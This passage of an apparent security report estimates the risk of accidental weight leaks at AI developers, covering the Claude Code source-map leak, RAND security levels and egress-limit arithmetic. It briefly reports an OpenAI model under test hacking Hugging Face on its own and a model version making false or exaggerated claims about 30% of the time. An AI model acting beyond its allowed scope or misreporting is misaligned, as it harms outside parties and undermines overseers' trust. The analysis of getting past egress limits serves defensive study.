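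Mistral's miqu also leaked through a trusted recipient, a customer's employee. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the file. If each customer's copy has a different mark, the developer can tell whose copy leaked. Mensch did not ask for the file to be removed from Hugging Face and only suggested that the uploader might consider giving credit.

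Neither leak involved a wrong setting. Counting them as misconfigurations would roughly double the number of cases where something went wrong with a release.

The remaining cases are too few and too selectively discovered to give a rate. Wiz found Microsoft's link during an internet-wide search for misconfigured storage, and a curious reader noticed Nvidia's upload. An engineer who uploads the wrong folder and deletes it five minutes later may leave no public trace. The number of releases to count is also uncertain, because a company may update one model many times and could make a mistake in any upload.

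In three of the five cases below, those of LLaMA, miqu and WizardLM-2, the weights definitely reached people without the developer's full approval. People deliberately shared the first two models, and Microsoft's researchers deliberately published the third before it had passed its test. In none of the five cases did a developer accidentally publish a model that it meant to keep entirely to itself.

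| Date | Model | Route | Error or deliberate act | Did weights get out? | Was the model meant to stay closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 to June 2023 | Microsoft's image-recognition models | A download link opened the whole storage account | Error | Only the open models, as intended, so far as is known | No |
| March 2023 | LLaMA | Someone shared the files on 4chan | Deliberate, probably by an approved recipient | Yes | Partly: Meta offered it to approved researchers |
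| January 2024 | miqu | A customer's employee passed it on | Deliberate | Yes, in a compressed version | Partly: Mistral gave it to selected customers |
| April 2024 | WizardLM-2 | Researchers published it before a required test | Deliberate release, with a step missed by error | Yes, and users re-uploaded it | No |
| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano | An employee uploaded a parent directory | Error | Unknown before the official release | No |

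## Internal documents and source code exposed by AI developers

AI developers publish blog posts and software updates far more often than they publish models, and each time they could make the wrong file public by mistake. In March 2026, the public learned of two such mistakes at Anthropic within five days. The company had left unpublished drafts publicly readable on the system behind its website, and it then included the source code of Claude Code in a routine update.

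Neither mistake exposed model weights, but both happened at a frontier developer that keeps its models closed. Claude Code's release record is also public, so we can calculate the rate of mistakes per release.

### Drafts that anyone could request

Companies write and store web pages in a content management system (CMS) before putting them on their websites. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CMS needed no login and that every file staff uploaded was public unless someone marked it private. Anyone who knew how to request a file could therefore get it, even if it did not appear on the website.

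Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, found the material separately. Pauwels reviewed it for Fortune and counted close to 3,000 files that had never appeared on Anthropic's news or research pages. Fortune notified Anthropic on 26 March, and the company cut off public access the same day.

Many of the files were logos, banners and images left over from old blog posts. A few were more sensitive, including a document about a private retreat for the heads of large European companies that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, planned to attend, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Even if 30 of the files were sensitive, they would be only 1% of the total, so the number of files is a poor guide to the harm.

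The most valuable file was a draft announcement of a new model, Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic described Mythos in the draft as the most powerful model it had developed and placed it in a new tier above Opus, until then the company's largest. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos was far ahead of any other model at hacking tasks, and therefore planned to give it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their own software. After questions from Fortune, the company confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

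This information was commercially valuable, since rivals learned about the model, its place in the product range and its launch plan, but it was not dangerous. The draft warned that Mythos could help attackers, but the reported passages describe no attack methods or weaknesses in the model's safeguards. The draft also had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic apparently meant to publish something like it soon.

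Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that its AI tools played no part. It described the material as early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Fortune's reporting does not contradict this. But the extent of the harm depended on what staff happened to upload, because the same default would have applied to a confidential test report.

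### Thirteen days, and an incomplete fix

iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* gives a technical account of the exposure. The draft's own record shows that someone created and last edited it on 13 March, so it was public for at most 13 days before the news broke. The leftovers from old blog posts had probably been accessible for longer. Anthropic has not said when the wrong setting began.

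According to iter.ca, Anthropic used Sanity, a content management system (CMS) that by default lets anyone read a project's published content through its programming interface. Some websites need this because their pages fetch text directly from the CMS. Anthropic's site didn't, because the company's own servers assembled its pages, so the company could have turned off public read access without affecting visitors.

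According to iter.ca's reconstruction, staff had probably marked the Mythos article as published in the CMS, but the website had no page to display it, so they could easily have believed it was still private. Fortune gave a slightly different account, in which uploads were public unless marked private. Both could be right if Fortune's explanation applies to images and PDFs and iter.ca's applies to article text.

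Anthropic's first fix removed the current version of the article but left earlier versions readable. Sanity keeps old revisions, for a year by default on its enterprise plan, and anyone allowed to read a document can also read its history. iter.ca retrieved the article by requesting an earlier version. Passwords deleted from GitHub repositories also stay readable in earlier versions of the files.

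iter.ca emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. on 26 March and got a reply nine minutes later. By the next morning Anthropic had turned off all public reading. That is far quicker than most of the owners of open buckets who received warnings, and it supports the assumption that a frontier developer would act fast once it knew about an exposure. But Anthropic seems not to have noticed this one until a journalist called.

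Finding the exposed content took little skill. Image addresses on Anthropic's website contained the project's identifier, so iter.ca asked Claude to try requests to the matching part of Sanity, and Claude retrieved the site's content. Nolan also notes that AI coding tools make it easier to search for exposed files and spot patterns in their names. Obscure addresses will probably offer less protection as these tools improve.

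### The debugging file in Claude Code

Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code as nearly 2,000 files in a language called TypeScript. Before a release, a tool called a bundler combines them into a compressed program with short names and no comments. This version still runs but is hard for people to read.

A source map is a debugging file that links each part of a compressed program to the matching line of the original code. Engineers use it to trace a crash back to the code that caused it. The map can also contain the full text of the original code, which lets anyone who has the map rebuild the source files.

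Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* reports that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a 59.8-megabyte source map, from which people recovered about 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic had published the update on npm, a public registry where programmers download software packages. For the code to leak, the bundler had to produce a map and the packaging step had to include it. Developers can list files to leave out of a package, but Trend Micro says Anthropic's list did not cover source maps.

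Chaofan Shou noticed the map and announced it on X on 31 March. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March and Trend Micro to 31 March, so he found it within about a day of release.

In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The company said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. DevOps Daily's *Claude Code Source Leaked via npm Source Maps* quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that the release process had "a few manual steps" and that the team had not done one of them correctly.

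Paz suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this to Fortune, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). If Anthropic is right, the problem is arguably more serious, because the normal process let through a debugging file of almost 60 megabytes. Checking the contents of the finished package would have caught it.

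### Who switched the source map on

Claude Code's bundler is part of Bun, a set of programming tools that Anthropic owns. Trend Micro and InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* both state that Bun makes source maps by default. But as of November 2026, Bun's documentation lists the default as "none", so a programmer has to choose another setting to get a map. The default could have been different in March, though none of the accounts of the leak mentions a change.

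NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* blames a bug in Bun instead. Bun did have a fault that made it produce and serve source maps even when programmers had switched off development mode. But according to Bun's description of the fix, the fault was in the code that serves web pages. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) reports that Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, said Claude Code, which runs in a text terminal, does not use that code.

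So someone at Anthropic most likely turned the source maps on, perhaps because engineers needed them to investigate crashes. *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper on security checks for AI-generated code, says the cause was a setting in the project's TypeScript configuration file. Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation, which is also doubtful because that setting controls TypeScript's own compiler, while Bun's bundler has a separate option for source maps.

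A safer default in Bun could have prevented the leak if Bun had produced the source map by default, but not if Anthropic's engineers wanted the map for internal use. In that case, the mistake was including it in the public package.

### The code and the archive

Sources also disagree about what the map contained. Axios and InfoQ write that it pointed to a zip archive of the code on Anthropic's cloud storage, while Trend Micro and *VibeGuard* say the map itself held the code.

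The second account has better support. The security company Penligent notes that people who posted copies described unpacking the map from version 2.1.88 and rebuilding the source from it. The file's size is also consistent with this account, since 59.8 megabytes for 512,000 lines is about 117 bytes per line, which leaves room for the original text and the data linking it to the compressed program. The size alone doesn't prove that the text was there, but together with the accounts of people who unpacked the file, it makes this very likely.

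It is less clear whether Anthropic's storage also held an archive, and this question matters more for model weights. The archive was reportedly in a storage bucket at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose buckets are private until someone makes them public. If the bucket was Anthropic's, making it public was a second mistake by the company, and the same mistake with another bucket could expose weights.

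But the reported address ended in "r2.dev", which Cloudflare uses for public buckets in general, so it doesn't show who owned the bucket. An outsider could have extracted the code and uploaded the archive. Anthropic's statement mentions only a packaging error. On this evidence, the case should not count as a confirmed open bucket at a frontier developer.

### What the code revealed

The list of features that Anthropic had built but not released was probably the most useful part for competitors. Axios reports dozens of switches for such features, including one for a background assistant that keeps working while the user is away. Competitors could also study how Anthropic divides tasks among AI agents and how Claude Code stores information between sessions. Much of Claude Code's performance depends on this software as well as on the model.

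Some of the contents were embarrassing. *Inside Claude Code* reports internal figures showing that one version of Capybara made false or exaggerated claims around 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. The codename Capybara also appeared in the Mythos draft. The code also contained a feature designed to stop Claude from revealing internal information when Anthropic's employees used it on public projects, but this feature had no effect on what the company put into its own packages.

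People disagreed about how much the leak helped attackers. Paz told Fortune that details of Anthropic's internal interfaces could help sophisticated groups understand how it runs its models and perhaps get around safeguards. *VibeGuard* adds that the maps contained the addresses of internal databases. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement about credentials, because an address is not a password, but an intruder could use the addresses to find the databases.

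InfoQ quotes the opposite view, that anyone who really wanted this information already had it. Every user's computer had the compressed program, including the instructions that Claude Code sends to the model, so a determined attacker could already have studied it. Users can also tamper with safeguards that run on their own machines. These are good reasons not to exaggerate the leak. But the original names and comments made the code much faster to study and explained why the programmers had written it as they did.

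The code was commercially valuable and somewhat useful to attackers. Nolan confirms that the package did not contain the Claude models' weights, so nobody obtained the models from it.

### Copies and takedown notices

Shou's post drew millions of views, and within hours people had copied the code to GitHub. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the code had more than 40,000 forks, or copies under other accounts, by the time Anthropic removed the package.

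Anthropic then asked GitHub to remove the copies. According to Ars Technica, the request listed one repository and nearly 100 of its forks, but GitHub took down a network of 8,100 repositories. GitHub did so because Anthropic had stated in the request that all or most of the forks infringed its copyright to the same extent. The takedown included many legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public repository. AkitaOnRails reports that Anthropic asked GitHub the next day to restore everything except the main copy and 96 forks.

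Within 24 hours of the leak, a group that was already using fake AI tools to spread malware began offering "leaked" copies of Claude Code on GitHub. These copies installed software that steals passwords and lets strangers route internet traffic through the victim's computer. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related names created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two of them were distributing malware. Criminals could use the same trick with leaked weights, which would attract even more curious people.

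### Faulty releases as a share of all releases

Anthropic first published Claude Code on npm on 24 February 2025. According to DepScope's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code*, the package had 472 versions by 24 July 2026, or nearly one a day.

The total number of versions was smaller at the time of the leak. Ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* listed 348 versions on 7 March 2026, when the newest was 2.1.71. Version 2.1.88 came at most 17 releases later, so it was between the 349th and the 365th. DepScope listed 390 versions on 28 April, and that pace suggests 2.1.88 was about the 360th.

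The number of faulty releases is harder to establish. Axios called the March leak the second "in just over a year", and Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025. A takedown notice that Anthropic (2025) sent to GitHub in March 2025 supports Nolan's report. The notice quotes the description of a project called OpenAGI, whose creator had extracted the TypeScript code from the official Claude Code package. GitHub applied the notice to 15 repositories.

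InfoQ writes that the 2026 leak was "reportedly" the third of its kind, but gives no date or version number for the extra one. It also says that several 2025 versions contained source maps, so the higher count may come from treating one episode as two. Trend Micro calls the leak Anthropic's second in two months, counting the Mythos draft as the first.

The version lists don't show what each package contained, so they can't establish how many leaks there were. They also have gaps. Versions 2.1.57, 2.1.60 and 2.1.65, for example, are missing from the 7 March list, and Anthropic may have withdrawn them or never published them. The evidence best supports two separate leaks, with a third possible.

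| Faulty releases | Releases counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 360, up to the 2026 leak | 1 in 180 |
| 3 | about 360, up to the 2026 leak | 1 in 120 |
| 2 | 472, up to July 2026 | 1 in 236 |
| 3 | 472, up to July 2026 | 1 in 157 |

Stopping the count at the leak overstates the rate, because the period then ends just after something went wrong. The longer period is fairer, provided that none of the releases from April to July had the same fault. Two faults in 472 releases is a rate of 0.42%, but with so few events the uncertainty is large. If each release had the same independent chance of a fault, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 65.

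The releases were not really independent, however. A team normally uses the same build settings for many versions in a row, so a wrong setting can affect all of them until somebody notices. If the 2025 fault was present in ten versions, there would be 11 faulty releases, a rate of 1 in 43. Counting separate leaks over time avoids this problem and gives two in 17 months, or about 1.4 a year.

Even that figure describes an unusual product. Claude Code is in the calculation because it leaked, and a closed-source tool that had never leaked would get no attention. OpenAI and Google already publish the source code of their comparable tools, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, so a stray source map would reveal little about them. However, thousands of programmers examine each version of Claude Code, and the same mistake in a less popular package might go unnoticed for years.

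The rate also applies to a process meant to send files to the public. A developer of closed models has no reason to send its weights through such a process, so multiplying 0.42% by its number of model launches would not give the chance of a weights leak. The rate does show that a skilled team can repeat a mistake about a year after it first caused a leak.

### Exposures at other developers

Like Anthropic, the Chinese developer DeepSeek has exposed internal data by mistake. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, secret keys and details of internal systems. Anyone who connected could also run commands on the database. DeepSeek closed off access soon after Wiz reported the problem, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone else had found the database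 first.

This exposure was more dangerous than either of Anthropic's in March 2026, at least for DeepSeek and its users. Chats can contain private information that users can't change afterwards, and an intruder could have tried the keys on other systems. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so the exposure did little to threaten their secrecy. But at a developer with closed models, an open database full of keys could be an intruder's first step towards the weights.

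Other companies have made documents about new models public too early, usually model cards, which summarise a model's tests, intended uses and limits. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro was publicly available online some hours before Google announced the model on 18 November 2025. In August 2025 GitHub published a post describing the versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 before OpenAI had announced them, then deleted it. OpenAI had no control over that mistake because it happened on a partner's website.

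These early leaks did little more than embarrass the documents' owners, who had already approved most of the contents for release. Rivals gained only a few hours' notice. The Mythos draft was more useful to competitors because Anthropic had not yet announced the model.

According to Nolan, a developer discovered in late 2025 that Apple had also left debugging files active on its redesigned App Store website, which let anyone with a browser read the site's internal code. Apple has far more experience publishing software than Anthropic, so inexperience can't fully explain these exposures.

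| Date | Developer | What outsiders could get | How long it was available | Most serious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Chats, secret keys and control of a database | Not known | Dangerous for users and the company |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Source code of an early Claude Code | Not known | Commercially valuable |
| November 2025 | Google | Model card for Gemini 3 Pro | Some hours | Embarrassing |
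| March 2026 | Anthropic | Close to 3,000 website files, including the Mythos draft | At most 13 days for the draft | Commercially valuable |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Source code of Claude Code 2.1.88 | About a day at most before discovery | Commercially valuable, with some help to attackers |

None of these cases is known to have exposed detailed results of hazardous-capability tests or an unpatched weakness in a model's safeguards. This is only weak evidence that such documents are secure. Journalists and enthusiasts look for news of unreleased models, and may not recognise a technical appendix as important. A developer that was the first to find such a document exposed would also have good reasons not to announce it.

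### A list that could help attackers

The clearest recent example of accidentally published material that could help attackers is a list of names of software packages that don't exist. Language models sometimes recommend such packages. An attacker who knows which names the models invent can register one, fill the package with malicious code, and wait for programmers to install it on a model's advice. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), an academic study of this problem in frontier models, produced the list.

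The researchers meant to keep the list private, and first warned organisations that could act on it. On 30 April 2026, one day after that disclosure, a researcher on the team mistakenly uploaded the full list to the project's public repository. A copy also went into an open research archive, where people downloaded it 20 times. The team did not notice for 84 days.

The team told the security company Socket about the mistake and in August removed the folder from the current version of the repository. The list was still in the repository's history and in the archive. On 7 November, 191 days after the upload, the team cleared the history, restricted the archived files and told the security staff of PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, about the exposure.

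The harm is probably modest, because a registry can block the names or watch for new packages that use them. But the list is more directly useful to an attacker than the Mythos draft, and 20 downloads could matter more than thousands of copies of an unreleased feature list. Somebody also made a public fork of the repository on 26 July, and it still contains the list. The researchers could have prevented this by taking the repository offline when they discovered their mistake three days earlier.

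## How frontier weights are stored and who can reach them

The mistakes at Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic mostly happened in systems that send files to the public. A closed model's weights are kept on other systems, so which errors could expose them depends on where the copies are and who can read them. RAND's 2024 report describes in detail where copies tend to be. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published accounts of how they protect their weights, though these include few numbers.

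### Where the copies are

A developer needs its weights in several places at once. RAND considered five settings: training, research on trained models, use by the developer's own staff, the public service, and on-premises deployment, in which another organisation runs the model itself.

The first copies of the weights are made during training, when the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which it can resume if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model. RAND warns that old checkpoints, and copies that a researcher meant to keep only briefly, can stay in storage after everyone has forgotten them.

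Once a model is trained, researchers need it for experiments. RAND points out that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights. Outside evaluators can often work with much less access. Anthropic now asks evaluators who test its models for hacking ability to allow only one outside connection from the test environment, to the model's API (the interface through which programs send it questions), so the weights can stay on Anthropic's servers.

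Engineers also make compressed versions of the weights that are cheaper to run. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 shrinks a 2-terabyte model to 500 gigabytes. RAND notes that four-bit versions still perform decently, so a leak of the smaller file could be nearly as serious.

A developer serves the public by loading the weights onto inference clusters, groups of servers that answer users' questions. Some of these clusters may belong to cloud companies, which rent out data centres and also sell access to developers' models. The safety of those copies depends partly on the cloud companies' staff.

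| Copy | An ordinary error that could expose it | An ordinary error that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Someone opens its storage to the public or leaks a key that can read it | Someone leaves a debugging file in a software update |
| Research or evaluation copy | An engineer puts it in a poorly protected bucket or shares a link that opens too much | An outside tester with only API access chooses a wrong network setting |
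| Compressed version | Someone uploads it to a public repository | Someone attaches the wrong file to an email, since the weights are still far too large to send that way |
| Inference cluster | Someone leaks an administrator's key or opens the storage from which the servers load the weights | A customer leaks an API key, which gives access only to answers |
| Cloud partner's copy | The partner's staff set the wrong permission | One of the partner's customers opens its own bucket, which doesn't contain the weights |

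Research copies and compressed versions are probably the easiest to expose by accident, because people move them around for their work. An inference cluster has more contact with the internet, but its users connect to a program that returns text and can't request the weights file.

### What RAND says about error

RAND's report on theft lists 38 routes an attacker could take to the weights. Three of them bypass the main security system through a wrong configuration, an extra copy with weaker protection, or a neglected alternative way to log in. The report lists exposed credentials separately. It treats all of these errors as openings for an attacker and doesn't consider what happens if nobody attacks.

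RAND's experts scored how likely a single attack by each route was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Their scores can't be converted into a yearly rate of accidental misconfiguration, because they combine the chance that a weakness exists with the attacker's ability and willingness to use it.

RAND cites one relevant figure, from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which catalogues breaches in the United States. Of more than 20,000 breaches, over 11% involved an organisation unintentionally disclosing information. That is close to the share of breaches involving errors in recent editions of Verizon's study. Both figures are shares of known breaches, not rates per company.

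RAND also includes cases in which a company has a security policy but hasn't put it into practice. For example, a developer might forbid researchers to keep weights outside approved storage but never check whether they comply.

The report sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. The rules about copies of the weights become stricter at each level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main rules on storing weights |
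|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The developer restricts and logs access, and trusts staff to keep sensitive data on company systems |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and the developer prevents or searches for copies that break the rules |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Weights stay in a few central locations, and staff can't simply make another copy |
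| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Storage is physically separate, and hardware limits how much data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage has no network connection, except where the public service needs one |

Moving from level 2 to level 3 probably does the most to prevent accidental exposure. At level 2, researchers may still have several copies that nobody tracks. At level 3, RAND would allow no more than 20 people to make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy. RAND designed these rules largely to guard against disloyal employees, but the rules would also stop an honest engineer from putting a copy in the wrong storage bucket.

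Level 3 also requires the developer to frequently compare the software that protects the weights with a secured reference copy. RAND says that a mismatch might mean a breach or "a simple mistake", and that the developer must correct it either way. Much of what levels 4 and 5 add, such as protection against eavesdropping on a computer's electrical signals, would do little to prevent accidents.

Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND wrote in 2024 that security level 5 was not yet achievable.

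RAND's 2026 follow-up extends the framework to technical know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 routes of attack and propose five further levels of security. RAND adds that most frontier developers might already follow the lower-level measures, because these closely match ordinary good practice.

### What developers say they do

In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of its most capable models, mainly from sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls include two-person approval for access to the weights, stricter procedures for changing systems, and a rule that staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic also introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing data. In its full report on these measures, Anthropic wrote that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

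OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes similar protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI encrypts them in storage and in transit, requires approval from several people for access, and keeps detailed logs. It limits how fast authorised staff can get data through the interfaces to a model's parameters, and it runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing traffic by default. It screens both employees and contractors.

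Some of these protections work better against errors than others. Two-person approval can stop a single engineer from exporting the weights, but only if the export goes through the approval system. It doesn't stop a stranger from downloading a file from an open bucket, because that download requires no approval.

Encryption won't protect a file if the storage service automatically decrypts it for everyone with permission to read it, and someone accidentally gives that permission to the public. From level 2, RAND recommends keeping the encryption keys in a separate system with its own login. A stranger could then download the file from an open bucket but couldn't read it.

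Anthropic says it automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code, which engineers use to set up servers and storage, before merging them into the main codebase. If a storage bucket's permissions are set in that code, the review could catch a mistake before it takes effect. It would probably miss a change that someone makes by hand on the cloud provider's website.

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their protections in 2026. Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems containing weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and retired old configurations. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that it also cut permanent privileges, removed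 potentially vulnerable shared services, and isolated riskier work from the internet. OpenAI designed the isolation so that one compromised service could not by itself let data out.

These are the companies' own accounts. OpenAI says outside auditors and testers check its controls, but neither company says how many copies of its weights exist, how many people can read them or how low its egress limit is. Many of the protections are also new. Anthropic's effort began in April 2026, and in August OpenAI wrote that it had only "started implementing" its stronger requirements. The absence of known leaks before 2026 is therefore little evidence of how well the current protections work.

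### What an egress limit can and can't slow down

An egress limit makes copying slower, and the time needed is simple to calculate:

time to copy = size of the file ÷ amount allowed out per unit of time

RAND suggests two limits on how much data can leave. At level 3, researchers could run any code on the weights, but only through an interface that released less than about 1% of the weights' size per year. At level 4, hardware would limit the total sent over all outgoing connections to perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 2-terabyte model, the limits would be 20 and 100 gigabytes per year. RAND also gives the example of a server limited to sending 400 kilobytes per hour.

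| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy a 500-gigabyte compressed version |
|---|---|---|
| None, on a connection of 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 gigabytes per day | 200 days | 50 days |
| 100 gigabytes per year | 20 years | 5 years |
| 20 gigabytes per year | 100 years | 25 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | about 570 years | about 140 years |

Even the 10-gigabyte daily limit, which is far looser than anything RAND suggests, would give a developer more than six months to notice someone copying the full file. Anthropic uses its limits partly for detection, because unusual traffic can reveal an attempt to take the weights, which the security system can then block. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that an intruder would struggle to finish copying before anyone noticed.

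The compressed version takes a quarter of the time, and a thief might not need all of it. RAND suggests that even a quarter of the weights of some models could provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of the file's size. For a 2-terabyte model, that means planning for a theft of 200 gigabytes, which would take two years at 100 gigabytes per year.

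An intruder could also combine the quotas of many users. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of 1 gigabyte per month, with perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take 50 gigabytes per month and copy the compressed weights in ten months.

Strict limits on outgoing data are hardest to apply to the public service, because its answers count toward the limit. At about four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), a limit of 100 gigabytes per year would allow 25 billion tokens. That would supply about 68,000 people with 1,000 tokens each per day, far fewer people than use a popular chatbot. A developer would need many separate clusters, each with its own limit, or a looser limit combined with close monitoring. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits, and some thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

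None of this slows a download from internet-facing storage. If someone makes a cloud bucket public, downloads from it bypass the protected cluster, so the first row of the table applies however strict the cluster's limit is.

An egress limit might stop the weights from reaching a misconfigured cloud bucket, but often it can't, because a training cluster needs a fast connection to approved storage to save large checkpoints quickly. Saving 2 terabytes in ten minutes, for example, takes about 27 gigabits per second. If the approved storage is a cloud bucket, one wrong permission could expose a file that was saved there without exceeding the egress limit.

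### Using Mythos without having its weights

In April 2026 there were reports that people had used Claude Mythos without authorisation. As with xAI's leaked keys, people could use the model without having its weights, so these reports are not evidence that anyone outside Anthropic had a copy.

The developer can cut off such use, and its logs may show what the person asked. But access alone can be dangerous, especially if the usual safeguards are off. Anthropic says that organisations testing its models for hacking ability, and some early partners, use versions with reduced safeguards. Someone who got into one of those accounts could do more harm than an ordinary user.

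In theory, someone could also work out the weights from a model's answers. RAND cites researchers who recovered one part of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. RAND estimated that extracting all of a model's weights at 100 tokens per second would probably take months. That seems much too short for someone who receives only text, because at that speed and four bytes per token, receiving 2 terabytes of text would take about 160 years. Training a new model to imitate the answers is more practical, but the new model would have different weights.

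The Mythos case does suggest that limiting a model to selected organisations doesn't guarantee that only they will use it.

### Why general error rates may be too high or too low

Exposure rates at ordinary companies probably overstate the risk to a developer's main copies of the weights, but they may understate the risk to copies that researchers and partners make.

Cloud scans suggest that roughly 1 bucket in 600 to 1,100 exposes sensitive files, but a large company may have thousands of buckets and need only a handful for the main copies of its finished weights. Those few also get more attention. For security level 3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and few of the companies in the scans can have had anything similar.

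A public access block on the whole cloud account would lower the risk further. Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention this setting in their security documents, though they very likely use it. The block covers only the accounts where a company has turned it on.

The number of experiments is the main reason to expect a higher rate. Each new project may need another copy, storage location and set of permissions, and a researcher in a hurry may reuse old settings without checking them. Anthropic writes that by April 2026 its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because it was building new infrastructure quickly. When it later reviewed its test environments, it found various misconfigurations, although none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

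Outside contractors' systems have settings that the developer doesn't control. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had left machines in an outside evaluator's tests connected to the internet. Neither company had known, and Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The error doesn't appear to have exposed any weights, but if an evaluator or cloud partner held a copy of the weights, a similar mistake could also go unnoticed.

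OpenAI acknowledged that AI agents inside a lab also caused unintended data releases in 2026 (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*).

Small derived copies may be the easiest to overlook. A developer might train a smaller model to imitate its best one, or save only the changes that further training made to the weights. A file of changes has little use without the original model, but the smaller model works by itself and could keep some of the larger model's dangerous abilities. A 20-gigabyte model takes less than three minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. Staff would also pay less attention to it than to a 2-terabyte file, and may not think of it as frontier weights.

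## Estimating the yearly chance of accidental weight exposure

There are two ways to estimate how often a frontier developer's error will let an outsider copy the complete weights of a closed model. One is to work out what rates would fit the public record, which contains no such case. The other is to list the routes by which it could happen, estimate the rate for each and add them up. The first method has very little data and the second needs many assumptions, so each is a check on the other.

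### Checking the record again

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks of LLaMA and miqu that RAND cites don't count as accidental exposure, because people shared those models deliberately. Leaks also seem rarer than some researchers expected. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) states that "we should expect model weight leaks to be frequent", but miqu is the only well-known case since then that comes close.

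Several events in 2026 sound like exceptions. In April, outsiders reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos model by guessing where it was (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). That may have been an accidental exposure of access, but the forecasting site Mantic notes that Anthropic said nobody had stolen the weights.

CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model under test hacked Hugging Face on its own in July. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July*, 14 forecasters give a 7% chance of confirmation that the attack also took OpenAI weights. Even if confirmed, this would be primarily an attack, and would count as accidental exposure only if a misconfiguration had made the weights reachable.

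The strangest candidate is *numbat*, a page that was on Hugging Face at the start of November. In it, an anonymous user, burner22, claims to have a checkpoint of an unreleased Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters. The page lists only the first of 772 files, about 0.1% of the supposed model, and that file is useless without the rest. The evidence is weak because the codename had been public since the Claude Code leak in March, and anyone can fill a file with numbers in a consistent format. The uploader also refuses to explain how they got the files, so even a genuine checkpoint could have been stolen rather than exposed by accident. The case should be counted only if someone confirms that the model is genuine and that a misconfiguration exposed it.

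The count of known cases is therefore still zero. The number of lab-years is less certain. Twenty, from five developers over the four years from 2023 to 2026, is a generous assumption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for only 12 of those lab-years. The other eight depend on how one counts companies such as xAI, which was founded in 2023, and Meta, which published the weights of its main models for much of the period.

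### What a clean record rules out

If each developer has the same chance p of a leak each year, and each lab-year is independent of the others, the chance of no leak in 20 lab-years is (1 − p)²⁰.

| Yearly chance of a leak | Chance of no leak in 20 lab-years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 15% | 4% |

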